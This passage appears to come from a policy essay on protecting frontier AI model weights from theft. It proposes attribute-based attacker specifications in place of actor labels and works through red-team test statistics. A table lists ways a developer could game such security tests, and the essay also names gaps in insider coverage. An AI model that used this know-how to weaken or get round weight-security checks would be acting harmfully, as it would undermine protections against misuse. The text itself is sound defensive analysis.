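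Google DeepMind's reason for recommending only level 2+ against weapons misuse also depends on the old link between actor category and capability. It argues that people with low to medium resources would gain most from a model's help with such weapons, and that they are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal the weights. The second claim would no longer hold if AI let poorly resourced people mount OC3 attacks. That hasn't clearly happened yet, since the known attackers who used AI to exceed their own skill did not get past strong defences. The argument also assumes that the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person, but a skilled thief could sell or publish the weights.

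Adding a date to an actor label is one way to keep its meaning from changing. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it asks whether a given threat actor could already cause the harm with tools available in, for example, 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons similarly measures a model's help against a baseline in which only the best AI of 2023 is available. A security requirement could refer to "criminal groups as they were in May 2025". The requirement would then be a capability rule in practice, and the developer would know which year's evidence to use.

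Numbers can become outdated too. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) warned that the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, so laws that use a training-cost threshold might eventually need a capability threshold as well. Defining an attacker by budget has the same weakness, because $1 million buys more attack work each time AI gets cheaper.

### Rewriting one requirement

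"The weights must be secure against organised cybercrime groups" is a typical actor-based requirement, and Anthropic's 2025 list included such groups. The version below replaces the actor category with attributes. The headcount and budget follow RAND's OC3, and the other figures are invented. An attacker with all these attributes must have at most a 5 percent chance of copying the complete weights.

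| Attribute | What the attacker has | Can a tester reproduce it? | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 million, counting tools it already owns at their replacement price | Yes, from invoices and price estimates | Undervalue the existing tools |
| Time | Six months | Yes | Run a two-week test and assume the rest |
| Skill | Ten experienced professionals, with three zero-days in products the developer uses | Partly; the developer can give testers the access a zero-day would provide | Hire weak testers, or choose zero-days in unimportant products |
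| AI model access | The developer's best released model, without its safeguards | Yes | Allow too little computing |
| Inside access | One employee who cannot reach the systems that process the weights or request access to them | Yes, with a test account | Give the account fewer permissions than real staff have |
| Legal protection | Safe from arrest, but unable to compel any company to help | Mostly on paper | Overlook suppliers abroad that a government could compel |
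| Number of attempts | Twenty, each ending when defenders remove the attacker from the network | Yes | End an attempt at the first alarm |

The new wording is much clearer than the original, which left room for two engineers to disagree about whether an organised cybercrime group might bribe a researcher who works with the weights. The fifth row excludes that case, as Anthropic's 2025 footnote did. A board member who reads the row can see what the company has left out and object.

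The budget row includes the cost of the tools an attacker already has. Otherwise, an attacker with expensive tools could fall within the limit just because its next operation is cheap.

The AI row is meant to change. Each time the developer releases a better model, the assumed attacker also improves, on a publicly known date. Assuming the attacker has the developer's own model is cautious, because most criminals would have to get past its refusals or wait for a downloadable equivalent. But the developer can test with it immediately. OpenAI is already doing something close to this. In November 2026, it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to challenge its defences.

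Most of the evasions in the last column involve the test, and an independent tester who can set its conditions could prevent many of them. Omitting an attribute from the list is harder to prevent. For example, the list does not specify whether the attacker was already inside the network before the six months began, so a developer could satisfy every row and still lose its weights to someone who broke in last year. The requirement should therefore state whether the attacker starts inside the network, and the developer should look for missing attributes after every serious incident in the industry.

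### Objections to attribute lists

Critics could fairly say that such a list looks more exact than it is. The 5 percent limit shows how serious this is. If the attacker has twenty independent attempts, each one can have at most a 0.26 percent chance of success:

1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.0026

A system that lets in 14 percent of attempts would still stop twenty red-team attempts in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate above 0.26 percent with 95 percent confidence, the red team would need to fail about 1,170 times in a row.

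Testing each layer of security separately makes this more manageable. If the weights sit behind two independent layers and each stops 95 percent of attempts, only 0.25 percent get through both. About 59 straight failed attempts against each layer would support the 95 percent figure, and AI agents could make that many tests affordable. But the calculation holds only if the layers are independent, and they are not if one administrator's password opens both. Repeated attempts by the same model may also all miss the same flaw. The objection is right about the 5 percent figure, which a developer should treat as a design target, not a measurement. It is weaker against the rest of the list. A limit of three zero-days may be arbitrary, but engineers can design for it, whereas "organised cybercrime group" leaves them to guess how many zero-days the attacker has.

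Stronger attackers could learn from a published list that the developer does not expect to stop them. A developer could publish the attributes and keep most of the figures secret, as American nuclear regulators do. Anthropic has a similar procedure for its risk reports. It discloses that each redaction exists, shares the full report with at least 200 employees, and in certain cases has to give outside reviewers a nearly complete copy. Using this procedure for attacker specifications would let a few qualified people check the figures, but the public would have to trust them. Developers also reveal a good deal already. Anthropic announced in 2025 that its security standard did not cover insiders who could access the weights. That exclusion would interest a criminal more than the exact budget the developer assumes an attacker has.

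Without actor categories, executives and legislators may also lose a vocabulary they share with engineers. Most people have some idea of what "organised crime" means, but a minister is unlikely to remember seven attributes. A short label is useful in a speech or a board meeting, and it does no harm as long as engineers also have the full list.

The most serious objection is that a developer can choose an attacker it already knows how to stop, and listing the attacker's attributes does not prevent this. If anything, a longer list gives the developer more chances to make small choices in its own favour. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company widened its exclusion of insiders in the same month that it first applied the standard to a released model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published its reasons, and the timing does not show that it changed the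 attacker to meet the standard. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed the attacker because the threat had changed or because the new definition was more convenient. GAO had the same difficulty with changes to the nuclear design basis threat.

Competition also tempts developers to accept weaker security. Google DeepMind can accept less security than its framework recommends if its protection matches or exceeds what other companies give to similar models. If every developer had such a clause, none would have to be the first to improve. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. California's fines may not help much either, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise little.

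An attribute list at least makes it visible when a developer starts planning for a weaker attacker. If the number of zero-days falls from three to one between versions, anyone with access to both figures can ask why. A developer could also publish separate descriptions of the attacker it can stop today and the attacker it ought to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly describe the security an organisation would need against an attacker of a given capability, and leave others to judge whether it is worth the cost. Anthropic now lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry, so a reader can compare the two.

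Only someone other than the developer can set the minimum attacker capability it must defend against. The EU's Code comes close by requiring every security goal to include insiders and non-state outsiders, but it does not specify how capable they are. A regulator could set that level, and could also make the government mainly responsible for attackers above it, as nuclear security rules do.

### A name as an example

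The most practical wording combines a name with a binding definition:

> The weights must be secure against any attacker with the attributes listed below. One example is an organised ransomware group as of December 2026. If the example and the attributes conflict, the attributes apply.

RAND has the same rule for the titles of its levels. Developers already describe people who might misuse their models by capability and resources. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic explains "well-resourced team" in a footnote, with the example of a team that has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. Their descriptions of people who might steal the weights would be clearer if they did the same.

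Besides helping readers picture the attacker, the name can be used to trigger reviews. The requirement could call for a review within 90 days whenever a group of the named type exceeds the listed attributes, for example by using a fourth zero-day. The requirement would stay fixed between reviews, so engineers would know what to build, but it would not stay fixed for long after criminals had exceeded it. In the example with 100 criminal groups, the review would begin when investigators identified the first group that could mount an attack of more than 1,000 hours, so the developer would not have to wait until forty could. Investigators see only some attacks, so the requirement should also set a regular review, perhaps every six months, in case they miss that first group.
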